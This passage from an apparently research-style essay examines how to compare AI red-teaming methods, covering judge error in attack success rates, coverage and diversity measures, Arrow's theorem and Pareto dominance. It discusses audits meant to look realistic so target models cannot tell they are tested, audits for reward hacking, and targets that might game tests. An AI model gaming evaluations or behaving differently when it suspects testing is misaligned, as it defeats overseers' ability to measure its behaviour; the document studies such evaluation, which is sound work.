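| System X | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| System Y | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

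System Y looks less safe only because the judge is readier to call its responses unsafe.

The same formula applies to two methods tested on one target. If the judge has the same error rates for both, the expected gap between their scores is the true gap multiplied by (TPR − FPR). This shrinks the gap but keeps the order, provided that TPR is larger than FPR. If the error rates differ, the order can change. Suppose the judge has the same error rates for one method as for System Y, and the same error rates for another as for System X. If the first method's true rate is 0.4 and the second's is 0.5, their expected scores are 0.54 and 0.46, so the worse method appears to lead by eight points.

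Such differences are likely because methods change what the target writes. Some lead it to write garbled or irrelevant text that a judge may mistake for compliance. One of the eight methods Nguyen and colleagues tested ranked first, with a mean success rate of 96.0%, under a judge that looked only for refusal phrases. It ranked last, at 2.7%, under a model that also scored how specific and convincing each answer was. They inspected 50 of the responses it drew from one target and found that 31 only restated the request in English.

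*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked automated judges against human labels for 6,642 responses. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the share of the judge's "successes" that people confirmed. Best-of-N can sample thousands of responses per request, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. The paper concludes that judges do little better than a coin flip, but people labelled only responses that one automated judge had already flagged as harmful. The sample therefore left out the refusals that judges classify easily, and it can't show how many real successes that judge missed.

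False positives build up over repeated attempts just as real successes do. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a false positive rate of 1% would wrongly credit a method with about 39.5% of its goals, given 50 independent tries at each. With 392 tries, the figure would be 98%, even against a target that never failed.

Researchers can correct for judge error if they know the error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating them from a sample with known labels and then solving the formula for the true rate:

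α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For both systems in the table, this gives 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5. But the correction magnifies errors when the judge is weak. If TPR and FPR are just 0.1 apart, an error of two points in the measured score becomes an error of 20 points in the corrected one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability and notes that reusing error rates from one model for another assumes that the judge makes the same errors on both. To compare methods, researchers need a labelled sample from each.

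### Comparable coverage, diversity and realism

Coverage depends on the number of attempts because a single success fills a cell, however many tries it took. Suppose each success falls at random into one of 100 cells. Expected coverage after n successes is then 1 − 0.99^n, which is 0.60 after 91 successes and 0.80 after 160. These match the coverage scores of the invented methods B and A, so the whole gap could come from running A for longer. Judge errors can also inflate coverage. With 50 tries per cell and a false positive rate of 1%, a method would appear to fill about 40 of the 100 cells against a perfectly safe target.

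The methods also need the same grid, the same labeller and equally demanding requests in each cell. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that an earlier study had used to test for forbidden political activities. They found that complying with only one of them would clearly break the relevant policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A method that filled a cell with requests like these would be credited with finding failures even when the model's responses were borderline or acceptable.

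Equal budgets are hard to arrange. *GreyZone* (2026) ran four commercial and open-source red-teaming services on the same 46 scenarios, three times each, and recorded the time and tokens they used. This equalises the number of runs but not the computation each run uses. Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to match the cost of their long audits to that of their refined ones. The long audits actually cost 59% to 81% as much as the refined ones, depending on the target, but about 10% to 30% more than the estimated cost of refinement with better reuse of stored computation. The budgets are close, but which approach had the larger one depends on whether refinement is counted at its actual or estimated cost.

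To compare diversity scores, researchers should compute them with the same embedding model on the same kind of text. *PersonaTeaming* calculates its main diversity score over all the prompts a method generates, while *OpenRT* defines diversity over successful attacks only.

The number of successes also affects the Vendi score and other diversity measures. Self-BLEU tends to make a more successful method look more repetitive, because each attack has more others it could match. *ASPIRE* (2026) reports the chance that two randomly drawn findings belong to different categories, and corrects it for sample size. Without the correction, a true value of 0.80 would average 0.64 with five findings and 0.79 with a hundred.

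Ecologists have the same problem when they count species in samples of different sizes. In 1968 Howard Sanders introduced rarefaction, which *Review and revamp of compositional data transformation* describes as randomly cutting the larger samples down to the size of the smallest. Red-teaming researchers can do the same with successful attacks. But *Diversity–Elevation Relationships of Vascular Plants in Austral Temperate Ecosystems Are Strata Dependent* notes that a sample large enough to describe a community with few species may be too small for a richer one. Likewise, 50 successful attacks might include nearly every kind that a repetitive method can produce but only a fraction of the kinds that a varied one can, so equal samples may understate the difference between the methods.

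Comparing the same number of successes from each method shows how repetitive its findings are. A developer who wants to know how much variety a week of testing will produce should instead use equal budgets, giving each method a week and keeping all its findings.

When *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) compares an attacker model before and after training, it includes only the harmful behaviours for which both versions produced at least two valid attacks. A drop in diversity therefore can't arise merely because the two versions attacked different behaviours.

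A realism win rate depends on which transcripts the tests are compared with. Lim and Neo included 10 sessions with misbehaviour among their 30 real ones, so that misbehaviour alone wouldn't reveal which transcript was the test. The same tests might well win less often against only well-behaved sessions. The order of presentation also matters. *measuring eval awareness the realism win rate is fragile* reports that judges tend to favour whichever transcript comes second.

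The resources available to each method can matter even more. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. Its average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8% in audits for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). If only one of two methods had such material, comparing their scores would be a poor test of the methods themselves.

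Picking the best of several results can also inflate a score. Ahlqvist and colleagues used half of the reference comparisons to choose the most realistic branch of each long audit and the other half to score it. If they had used the same comparisons for both steps, the win rate of these branches with Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have been 26% instead of 18%, almost level with the refined audits.

### What a ranking rule cannot repair

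Red teaming that only seeks an example of a failure doesn't need comparable scores. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt it because one confirmed example proves that the target can fail, whatever the budget. The conditions for comparison apply once someone uses the number or variety of such examples to claim that one method is better than another.

No rule for combining criteria can correct scores that fail these conditions. Suppose method A had far more attempts than the others, so its coverage score is too high by an unknown amount. Pareto dominance may then place A above a method that would have matched or beaten it on an equal budget. A weighted score can't remove the error, because changing the weight on coverage affects every method, not just A. A lexicographic ordering that puts coverage first may rank A at the top only because it had more attempts.

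When scores aren't comparable, researchers have to correct them or run the tests again. Chouldechova and colleagues note that correction is often impossible without detailed records of each attempt, and they had to run new experiments for their case study. For the five invented methods, it is enough to stipulate that all had equal budgets, the same measuring tools and an error-free judge, and that their diversity scores use equal numbers of successes. Any disagreement about their order then comes from the ranking rules.

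## Does Arrow's theorem rule out a fair ranking by several criteria?

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about rules that combine several people's rankings of the same options into one overall ranking. He listed a few conditions that such a rule should meet. Each looks modest, but he proved that no rule can meet them all when there are three or more options.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains that criteria can take the place of voters, since the proof doesn't require the rankings to come from people. Each column of the invented table then ranks the five methods as a voter would rank candidates. If Arrow's conditions are right for criteria too, no rule can turn the three columns into an acceptable ranking. Kenneth May used the analogy in 1954 to explain why one person's preferences sometimes form a cycle when the options differ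 in several qualities. Arrow and H. Raynaud applied the framework to industrial decisions in *Social Choice and Multicriterion Decision-Making* (1986).

### The cycle among A, B and C

The three columns order methods A, B and C as follows.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A (0.80) | B (0.60) | C (0.40) |
| Diversity | C (0.70) | A (0.50) | B (0.30) |
| Realism | B (0.25) | C (0.18) | A (0.10) |

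Suppose each criterion has one vote and the evaluator compares the methods in pairs. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two criteria to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same kind of cycle among voters in 1785.

Methods D and E don't break the cycle, because A, B and C each beat both of them by at least two criteria to one. A knockout tournament doesn't help either, because whoever sets the schedule can choose which of A, B and C wins. If A meets B first and the winner meets C, C wins. If B meets C first, A wins, and if A meets C first, B wins.

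Such cycles also occur in real benchmarks. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) compared language models on accuracy and efficiency and found cycles in 51 of a benchmark's 57 subjects.

### Arrow's conditions

Arrow asked whether some other rule could do better than majority voting. To state his conditions for criteria, we number the criteria 1 to n. We write x Rᵢ y if method x scores at least as high as method y on criterion i, and x Pᵢ y if it scores strictly higher. A profile ⟨R₁, …, Rₙ⟩ lists one ranking for each criterion. A rule f turns each profile into an overall relation R, whose strict part is P.

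| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for any combination of rankings. | f gives a result for every profile ⟨R₁, …, Rₙ⟩ of complete and transitive rankings |
| Complete and transitive ranking | The result orders or ties every pair and contains no cycle. | x R y or y R x; and if x R y and y R z, then x R z |
| Weak Pareto | A method that is better on every criterion ranks higher overall. | If x Pᵢ y for every i, then x P y |
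| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The overall order of two methods depends only on how each criterion orders those two. | If Rᵢ and R′ᵢ order x and y alike for every i, then R and R′ order x and y alike |
| No dictator | No criterion settles every pair on which it has a strict preference. | There is no k such that, for every profile and all x and y, x Pₖ y implies x P y |

Majority voting meets all of these except the demand for a transitive result.

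There are 541 ways to rank five methods if ties are allowed, so with three criteria an unrestricted domain contains 541³ profiles, or about 158 million.

A rule that awards points by rank breaks independence. Suppose a method gets five points for coming first on a criterion, four for coming second, and so on down to one. In the invented table, A and B tie on 11 points. If E's realism falls from 0.16 to 0.09, A moves up a place on realism and leads B by 12 points to 11, although neither A's scores nor B's have changed.

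Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, state the condition so that it also covers adding or removing a candidate. That version suits red teaming, where researchers keep adding new methods to the comparison.

### How one criterion comes to decide everything

The proof assumes that a rule meets every condition other than the ban on dictators, and shows that some criterion must then be a dictator. A group of criteria is decisive if one method ranks above another overall whenever every criterion in the group ranks it higher, whatever the remaining criteria show. By weak Pareto, the group of all three criteria is decisive. The proof then finds smaller decisive groups within it until it reaches a single decisive criterion, which is the dictator.

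It first needs a lemma: if a group prevails on a single pair when all the other criteria oppose it, the group is decisive for every pair. Suppose coverage ranks A above C, diversity and realism both rank C above A, and the rule puts A above C. To see what follows for A and E, imagine a profile in which coverage gives the order A, C, E. Diversity and realism both rank C above A and E, and may order A and E in any way. Then:

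1. A ranks above C overall, because the criteria order this pair exactly as before and independence requires the same result.
2. C ranks above E overall by weak Pareto, because all three criteria agree on it.
3. A therefore ranks above E by transitivity.

By independence, the position of C can't affect the order of A and E. So A ranks above E overall whenever it ranks higher on coverage, regardless of how the two rank on diversity and realism.

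The other member of the pair can be replaced in the same way. Suppose coverage ranks the methods in the order E, A, C, while diversity and realism rank both E and C above A. Then E ranks above A by weak Pareto, and A ranks above C as before, so E ranks above C. Repeating these two steps extends the result to every pair of methods.

With the lemma in hand, the decisive group can shrink. Take a profile in which diversity gives the order A, B, C, while coverage and realism both give B, C, A. All three criteria rank B above C, so B ranks above C overall. The rule now has to place A:

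- If A ranks above C, diversity has prevailed alone against the other two criteria. By the lemma, it is decisive for every pair.
- If A doesn't rank above C, then B must rank above A, since B is above C. Coverage and realism have prevailed together against diversity, so they form a decisive group.

In the first case diversity is a dictator and the proof is finished. Otherwise, coverage and realism form a decisive group of two, and the same argument splits that group, this time using the cycle in the invented table as the profile. Coverage and realism both rank B above C, so B ranks above C overall. If A ranks above C overall, the result matches coverage against the other two criteria. If not, B ranks above A, which matches realism against the other two. Either way, that one criterion is decisive for every pair, which makes it a dictator. With more than three criteria, the splitting takes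 more rounds.

Majority voting fails because it produces the cycle. Any rule that avoids the cycle must let one criterion overrule the other two on some pair of methods, and by independence that criterion must then overrule them on every pair.

### What each ranking rule gives up

Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out Pareto dominance, because dominance doesn't produce a complete ranking. In the invented table, it leaves seven of the ten pairs unranked. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, showed that when a rule may leave pairs unranked but must still be transitive, some group of criteria forms an oligarchy. The rule ranks one method above another if every member does, and it leaves a pair unranked if two members rank it in opposite orders, which gives each member a veto.

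An oligarchy can include any number of the criteria, and one with fewer criteria ranks more pairs. If all three criteria have a veto, the rule ranks three of the ten pairs. If only coverage and realism have one, it ranks five, adding B above C and B above E. If only coverage has one, the rule ranks all ten and is a dictatorship. An evaluator who wants to treat the criteria alike must give each of them a veto. If the Pareto condition is also strengthened slightly to cover methods that tie on some criteria, the resulting rule is Pareto dominance.

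Treating the open pairs as ties would not avoid the vetoes. Allan Gibbard showed that if a rule compares every pair, allowing ties, and only its strict preferences have to be transitive, Arrow's other conditions still lead to an oligarchy, a group whose members can each block a strict ranking.

A lexicographic ordering meets all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship. If coverage comes first, the methods in the invented table are ranked by coverage alone, because no two of them tie on it.

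Letting one criterion be a "dictator" is less objectionable than it sounds. In an election, the ban on dictators protects people whose wishes would otherwise count for nothing. Criteria have no wishes, so nobody is wronged if coverage always prevails. If the evaluator believes that no gain in diversity or realism could make up for one lost risk cell, the ban on dictators is the condition to drop.

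A weighted score violates independence as Arrow stated it, because it uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. With equal weights, A totals 1.40 and B totals 1.15. If A's coverage fell to 0.61 and its diversity to 0.31, A would still lead B on both criteria and trail on realism, but its total would fall to 1.02, below B's. The overall order would change even though each criterion still ordered the pair the same way. However, the order of A and B still depends only on their own scores, so the rule satisfies a natural version of the condition.

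#### Why score differences are not enough

The economist Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to cover numerical scores. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found that such scores avoid the impossibility only if they can be compared between people or, in this case, between criteria.

Suppose each criterion has a scale like temperature, where differences are meaningful but the unit and zero point are conventions. Replacing every score u on a criterion with a × u + b, where a is positive, then preserves the information in the scores, so it shouldn't change the overall ranking. Sen showed that Arrow's result still holds if each criterion can have its own a and b.

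A leads B on coverage by 0.80 to 0.60. Multiplying both scores by a = 0.05 and adding b = 0.57 changes them to 0.61 and 0.60. Since the rule must treat the original and rescaled scores alike, it can't distinguish a large lead from a small one. Comparison with a third method's score could show how large the lead is, but independence forbids the rule from using a third method to rank A and B. The rule can therefore use only which method is ahead on each criterion, so Arrow's theorem still applies.

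A weighted score needs the columns to share the same a, though each can have its own b. The gap between methods x and y, with weights wᵢ, then becomes:

Σ wᵢ(a uᵢ(x) + bᵢ) − Σ wᵢ(a uᵢ(y) + bᵢ) = a × Σ wᵢ(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y))

Since a is positive, the order stays the same. If the evaluator changes the unit of only one column, the order can change. Adding up the columns as printed puts A first. If the evaluator writes realism as a percentage, so that 0.25 becomes 25, B comes first with 25.9 and A falls to fourth with 11.3. The sum has no fixed meaning until someone decides how many risk cells a point of realism is worth. Rescaling every column to run from the worst method in the comparison to the best doesn't settle this, and it makes the order depend on which other methods are included.

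### Do Arrow's conditions suit criteria?

Philosophers of science have tested the analogy between criteria and voters most closely. Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists choose between theories by their accuracy, simplicity, scope and similar qualities, and that no single algorithm is right because reasonable scientists weight these qualities differently. Kuhn's argument leaves too many acceptable algorithms. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, pointed out that if Arrow's conditions apply to theories, the problem is worse because there are no acceptable algorithms.

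Okasha found each condition reasonable for ranking theories. If one theory beats another on every criterion, it should rank higher. Accuracy should not be a dictator, though a strict empiricist might want it to be, because real data contain random errors and a theory that fits the data perfectly fits the errors too. He recognised that an unrestricted domain would be too strong a requirement if, for instance, every gain in simplicity reduced accuracy, but he doubted that such trade-offs always hold.

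Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, gave another argument against the unrestricted domain. Nothing can change which of two theories is simpler, because a theory's simplicity is part of what it is, although new data can change which fits better. A criterion like simplicity is rigid, meaning that it can rank a given set of theories in only one way. If the domain is unrestricted, seven theories and two criteria give more than 2.2 billion profiles, but at most 511 of them can arise in Morreau's toy model of science. He argued that it makes no sense to require a rule to handle the rest.

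Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, accepted this criticism but not that it removed the danger of an impossibility result. Mathematicians have found many smaller domains on which Arrow's other conditions still conflict. Whether they conflict when one criterion's ranking is fixed and another's varies freely was an open question. Okasha reported a partial answer from John Weymark for two criteria without ties. An acceptable rule exists in that case, but any three theories include at least one pair whose order a single criterion always decides.

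Red-teaming criteria are less rigid than simplicity, because a method's realism and coverage can both change with the target. A measure that depends only on the wording of a fixed set of prompts, as perplexity does, would be rigid. Red-teaming criteria also don't vary with complete freedom, since coverage and diversity tend to rise together. Gordienko and colleagues reject the unrestricted domain condition for benchmarks because metrics behave systematically.

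An unrestricted domain is too strong an assumption for red teaming, but weakening it doesn't guarantee an acceptable rule. Some restrictions on the rankings prevent majority cycles. The invented table satisfies none of them, although its columns are ordinary.

### One table or all possible tables?

An evaluator might object that the theorem concerns hypothetical tables of results, while the task is to rank the methods in the one table they have. Independence compares the rankings a rule gives for two different profiles, so it places no constraint on a rule when there is only one. Ian Little raised a similar objection in 1952. He wrote that if people's tastes changed, we would have "a new world and a new order", and he saw no reason why the new order should resemble the old one in any particular way.

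This objection is weaker than it looks for red teaming. Arrow wanted a rule that people could choose before they knew the preferences it would have to combine. Evaluators have a strong reason to do the same, because anyone who picks the rule after seeing the scores can pick one that makes their preferred method win. They are also likely to run the same methods on a new target later and get a new profile. Even for one target, the measured scores contain errors, so an evaluator needs to know how the ranking would change if the scores were slightly different.

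In 1976 Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved versions of Arrow's theorem for a single profile, replacing independence with neutrality. A neutral rule treats two pairs of methods alike whenever each criterion orders both pairs the same way.

Neutrality has striking effects on the invented table. C beats A, D and E on diversity and realism, and loses to all three on coverage. A neutral rule must therefore place C above all three or below all three. Likewise, A must be on the same side of B and E, and B on the same side of C and E. Of the 30 orders that place A, B and E above D, only five satisfy these demands:

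| Order | How it arises |
|---|---|
| A, B, E, D, C | Same as coverage |
| C, A, E, B, D | Same as diversity |
| B, C, E, A, D | Same as realism |
| B, E, A, D, C | Coverage and realism each overrule the other two criteria |
| C, E, B, A, D | Diversity and realism each overrule the other two criteria |

Allowing ties adds no further orders. In all five, at least one criterion prevails whenever it stands alone against the other two.

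Two of the orders don't copy any column, so neutrality doesn't quite force a dictatorship here, because the table is small. In the version Morreau proves, a dictator is inevitable if the domain is rich, meaning that every possible pattern of rankings for three alternatives occurs somewhere in it. Three criteria can rank three methods in 13³, or 2,197, ways, but five methods give only 60 ordered triples. A single table would need at least 15 methods to give enough triples.

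Neutrality is also easier to reject than independence. A beats C by 0.40 on coverage but trails it by 0.20 on diversity. D beats C by only 0.10 on coverage and trails it by 0.45 on diversity. A neutral rule must rank D against C the same way it ranks A against C, because it uses only which method is ahead on each criterion. The equal-weight sum puts A above C and C above D, which seems sensible. The single-profile theorems therefore answer the objection about having just one table, but only for evaluators who ignore the size of the gaps.

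### Are the scores comparable enough?

Okasha thought Sen's work offered science the most promising way around Arrow's theorem, because some criteria provide more than a ranking. Bayesians, for example, score a theory by multiplying its prior probability (how plausible it was before the evidence) by the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. This rule satisfies weak Pareto, has no dictator, and compares two theories using only their own probabilities.

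Stegenga (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, accepted the impossibility but doubted that this solution is often available. Statisticians can measure a model's simplicity by counting its adjustable parameters, but biologists debating in the 1940s whether genes consist of protein or DNA had no parameters to count. Even where numbers exist, he argued, they are partly conventional, since a researcher could measure a theory's accuracy by summing the squares of its errors or, just as easily, their fourth powers. He concluded that criteria must share a scale before anyone can compare them.

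That last step is too strong, as Okasha replied. Even if each criterion has its own unit, percentage changes can be compared across criteria as long as every criterion has a natural zero and no score is negative. This is enough to avoid Arrow's impossibility result.

The invented scores have this form, so an evaluator could multiply them instead of adding them. C then ranks first with 0.050, followed by B with 0.045, A with 0.040, E just below A, and D with 0.010. Writing realism as a percentage multiplies every product by 100 and does not change the order. The evaluator still has to accept an exchange rate in which doubling one score always makes up for halving another.

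Stegenga's point about convention is harder to answer. In AutoPI's results, the full sweep was 81% more diverse than AutoDojo by mean cosine distance, but 185% more diverse by the Vendi score, so the percentage gain depends heavily on the measure. Red-teaming criteria provide more numerical information than most of Kuhn's, but evaluators have to defend their choice of measure before they can trade one criterion against another.

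Grading is another way to avoid Arrow's result, and it doesn't require differences between scores to be meaningful. An evaluator could grade each method as excellent, good, fair or poor on each criterion and rank the methods by their middle grade. With an odd number of criteria, this procedure meets all of Arrow's conditions when they are restated for grades instead of rankings, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows for voters. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes a similar approach for scientific theories. But the grades must mean the same thing for every criterion. Someone has to decide what level of realism matches "good" coverage, and if each criterion can have its own standard, a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies.

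Arrow's theorem therefore allows a complete ranking by several criteria if the evaluator is willing to compare scores or grades across them, but it does not determine which ranking to use. Adding the invented scores as printed puts A first, adding them with realism as a percentage puts B first, and multiplying them puts C first. All three rules satisfy weak Pareto, have no dictator and compare each pair by its own scores. Okasha made the same point about scientific theories. He argued that escaping Arrow's problem of having no acceptable rule leads to Kuhn's problem of having too many.

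## How far does Pareto dominance go?

Pareto dominance avoids Arrow's result by leaving some pairs unranked. In the invented table, it shows only that D ranks below A, B and E. No other method in the comparison dominates A, B, C or E, so these four form the undominated set.

Evaluators with different priorities can accept this result, because any rule that rewards higher scores will put A above D, however it trades off the criteria. Neither changing a column's unit nor adding or removing a third method affects this ranking. Evaluators can dispute only the list of criteria and the scores.

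The same reasoning explains why dominance rules out so few methods. If neither of two methods dominates the other and their scores differ, each leads on some criterion, and a rule that gives that criterion enough weight will favour that method. Dominance ranks only the pairs on which all such rules agree. A developer who can run just one method can rule out D but must still choose among the other four.

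### How many methods survive

In 1978 Jon Bentley and colleagues studied the average size of the undominated set. *Maximal Vector Computation in Large Data Sets* (Godfrey, Shipley and Gryz, 2005) gives a formula for this average for n methods, assuming that the criteria are statistically independent and ties are rare.

With two criteria, sort the methods from best to worst on one of them. Only the methods higher up the list can dominate the method in place i. It escapes if it is the best of the top i on the other criterion, which has probability 1/i. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected size of the set:

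Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

With three criteria, the method in place i escapes if no other method in the top i dominates it on the remaining two. On average Hᵢ of those i methods are undominated, so the probability is Hᵢ/i. The expected size is then:

H₁/1 + H₂/2 + H₃/3 + … + Hₙ/n

Each further criterion repeats this step. The table gives the results for 37 methods, the number in *OpenRT*.

| Independent criteria | Expected undominated methods, out of 37 |
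|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 16.2 |
| 6 | 27.5 |
| 10 | 36.0 |

With three criteria, dominance would remove about three quarters of the 37 methods, which is useful for a shortlist. With ten, it would remove about one method. Ilienko and Jin (2026) proved in *Pareto points in growing dimensions* that, as the number of methods n grows, the chance that any method dominates another tends to zero if the number of criteria is well above a threshold of about 2.885 × ln n. For 37 methods, the formula gives 10.4 criteria.

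Real criteria are rarely independent. If two criteria rank all 37 methods in the same order, only one method is undominated, and if they rank them in opposite orders, all 37 are. Conflict between criteria therefore leaves more methods undominated. With three independent criteria, 3.3 of five methods would be undominated on average, compared with four in the invented table.

When measures agree, fewer methods remain undominated, but two measures may agree only because they measure the same thing. In the AutoPI comparison of six methods, the full sweep matches or beats every rival on techniques covered, cosine distance and the Vendi score, so it dominates all five. Cosine distance and the Vendi score are both embedding measures, and they rank the methods almost identically. Ties also reduce the number of undominated methods, as Godfrey and colleagues point out. If several methods reach full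 coverage on a coarse grid, coverage can't keep any of them from being dominated by the others.

If many methods are undominated, one option is to relax the rule. Schibler and Suri, in *K-Dominance in Multidimensional Data*, study a version in which one method dominates another if it does at least as well on just k of the criteria and better on at least one of those. This can remove too many methods. With k = 2 in the invented table, the majority cycle among A, B and C returns, and no method is left undominated.

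### Changing the criteria

An author can stop a method from being dominated by adding a criterion on which it leads. Suppose D uses the fewest tokens. If token use becomes a fourth criterion, no method dominates D, however badly it does on coverage, diversity and realism. In OpenRT's tests on GPT-5.2, SeqAR had the lowest average perplexity, so no other method could dominate it in a comparison that included perplexity.

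Adding a criterion can make one method dominate another only if the two tied on all the earlier criteria. Without such ties, the undominated set either grows or stays the same. Splitting a criterion has the same effect. If the evaluator replaces overall coverage with separate scores for fraud, privacy and elections, D needs to lead on only one of them to remain undominated.

An author can also benefit from removing a criterion. Without realism, A dominates B and E as well as D, leaving C as its only rival. Leaving out competitors can help in a similar way. D covers more risk cells than C, so a paper that compared D only with C could truthfully report that D was undominated.

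Cost may well belong among the criteria, so an evaluator shouldn't reject every criterion proposed late. But the reason for including cost should hold whichever method it helps. Fixing the criteria and the methods to be compared before anyone sees the results makes it harder to add a criterion just to keep a method from being dominated.

### Realism against elicitation

The experiment by Ahlqvist and colleagues shows how these choices affect a real comparison. They ran standard and refined Petri audits on 149 scenarios against four targets. In a refined audit, the auditor drafts four possible moves at each turn. An instance of the target criticises each draft, the auditor rewrites it, and the instance picks whichever version looks more like real use. After two rounds, the four moves compete in a knockout, and the audit continues with the winner.

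The table shows how refinement changed the realism win rate and the amount of concerning behaviour that the audits drew out.

| Target | Realism, standard | Realism, refined | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

If only these two criteria count, refined audits dominate standard ones on three targets but not on GPT-5.5. However, refinement also reduced adherence to the intended scenario on all four targets, most steeply on GPT-5.5, where it fell from 0.88 to 0.73 in a subset of 50 scenarios. GPT-5.5's criticisms were partly responsible, because they took the test's specific aim into account about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. With adherence as a third criterion, refined audits don't dominate standard ones on any target.

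An audit that no longer tests what it was meant to test could look realistic simply because nothing unusual happens in it. Ahlqvist and colleagues checked for this by keeping only the scenarios in which refinement had reduced adherence little or not at all, and the gains in realism remained.

Refinement also uses more resources. In the comparison with long audits on a similar budget, neither approach dominates on any of the three targets tested, because the refined audits were more realistic but the most alarming branches of the long audits showed more concerning behaviour. The advice to choose between them based on whether the target might game the test adds a judgement that isn't part of Pareto dominance.

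Part of the long audits' lead in concerning behaviour came from drifting away from the scenario. On Sonnet 4.6, their most alarming branches had an average adherence of only 0.64. When Ahlqvist and colleagues considered only branches that stayed close to the scenario, the long audits scored 0.36 for concerning behaviour and the refined ones 0.35, on a scale from 0 to 1. The refined audits kept a clear lead in realism, at 27% against 15%. With a score for concerning behaviour just 0.01 higher, they would have dominated the long audits on those two criteria.

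Lim and Neo made a different trade-off by continuing real coding sessions. Their audits were more realistic than ones built from scratch, but they needed suitable sessions to continue and covered three narrow scenarios, all about coding. An evaluator who also needs tests of medical advice or election fraud can't conclude from the gain in realism that this method dominates building audits from scratch.

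### Dominance under sampling noise

The invented scores so far have been exact, but real scores are estimated from samples, so a gap of one hundredth may be due to chance. Suppose the evaluator estimates realism from 400 independent pairings per method. A's true rate is 0.10 and D's is 0.08, so the gap is about as large as its standard error, and D's estimate will be higher than A's about 16% of the time. When that happens, the estimates no longer show A dominating D.

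To claim that A dominates D, the evaluator has to show that A does at least as well on every criterion. One way is to test each criterion separately and claim dominance only if A passes every test. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing A, this procedure has at most a 5% chance of wrongly declaring A better on every criterion. But the procedure easily misses real dominance. If each of three independent tests has an 80% chance of detecting a real lead, all three will succeed only 51% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting the realism gap between A and D would take about 2,500 pairings per method.

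Judging dominance from the estimates alone is riskier. If two methods are equally good on all three criteria and the errors are independent, one will appear to dominate the other a quarter of the time.

Showing that a method belongs in the undominated set requires comparing it with every rival. Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, compared human writing with five ways of generating text from a language model. Under their procedure, human writing enters the set only if five separate tests rule out dominance, one for each generation method. They concluded that human writing was at least competitive with all five. The same procedure would need 36 tests for one of OpenRT's 37 methods.

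#### Generalised stochastic dominance

Results also vary from one target to another. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to handle this kind of variation when comparing classifiers across data sets. It separates three difficulties: criteria can conflict on one data set, the order of the classifiers can change on another, and the available data sets are only a sample. In red teaming, targets can take the place of data sets.

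Suppose methods X and Y have these scores on two equally likely targets.

| Target | Coverage, X | Coverage, Y | Realism, X | Realism, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

X scores higher on both criteria on the first target and lower on both on the second, so ordinary dominance on each target gives no overall answer. But on each criterion, X's gain on the first target (0.40 and 0.20) is larger than its loss on the second (0.10 on both). If larger differences matter more, X is better on average, and we don't have to decide how much coverage a point of realism is worth.

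Jansen and colleagues generalise this argument with utility functions, which give each combination of scores a single value u. They admit every function that meets two conditions:

- If one combination is at least as good as another on every criterion, it has at least as high a value.
- If one improvement is at least as large as another on every criterion with meaningful differences, it adds at least as much value.

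X then dominates Y if its expected value is at least as high under every admissible function:

E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)], for every admissible u

A computer can check this with linear programming, which finds the admissible function least favourable to X without trying each one. X dominates if its expected value under that function is still at least as high as Y's. To allow for sampling error, a permutation test repeatedly reassigns the observed results between the two methods at random and repeats the calculation. If X's actual result is better than nearly all the reshuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. This is evidence that the methods perform differently, but it doesn't prove that X dominates.

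The approach lets a gain on one target make up for a loss on another, so a score of 0.40 must mean the same thing on both. It also needs every criterion measured on every target, so *OpenRT*'s published results wouldn't be enough, because they include diversity scores for only one target.

Some pairs can still be unranked, so Jansen and colleagues include an optional threshold δ, the smallest difference in value that an admissible function may assign to a strict improvement. Raising δ excludes functions that assign almost no value to some improvements. This can rank more pairs, but it also adds an assumption about how much those improvements matter.

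### Tolerances and reference points

Epsilon-dominance ignores small losses, so one method epsilon-dominates another if it is worse by no more than a tolerance ε on any criterion. With a tolerance of 0.01 for concerning behaviour, refined audits would epsilon-dominate the adherence-controlled long audits of Sonnet 4.6.

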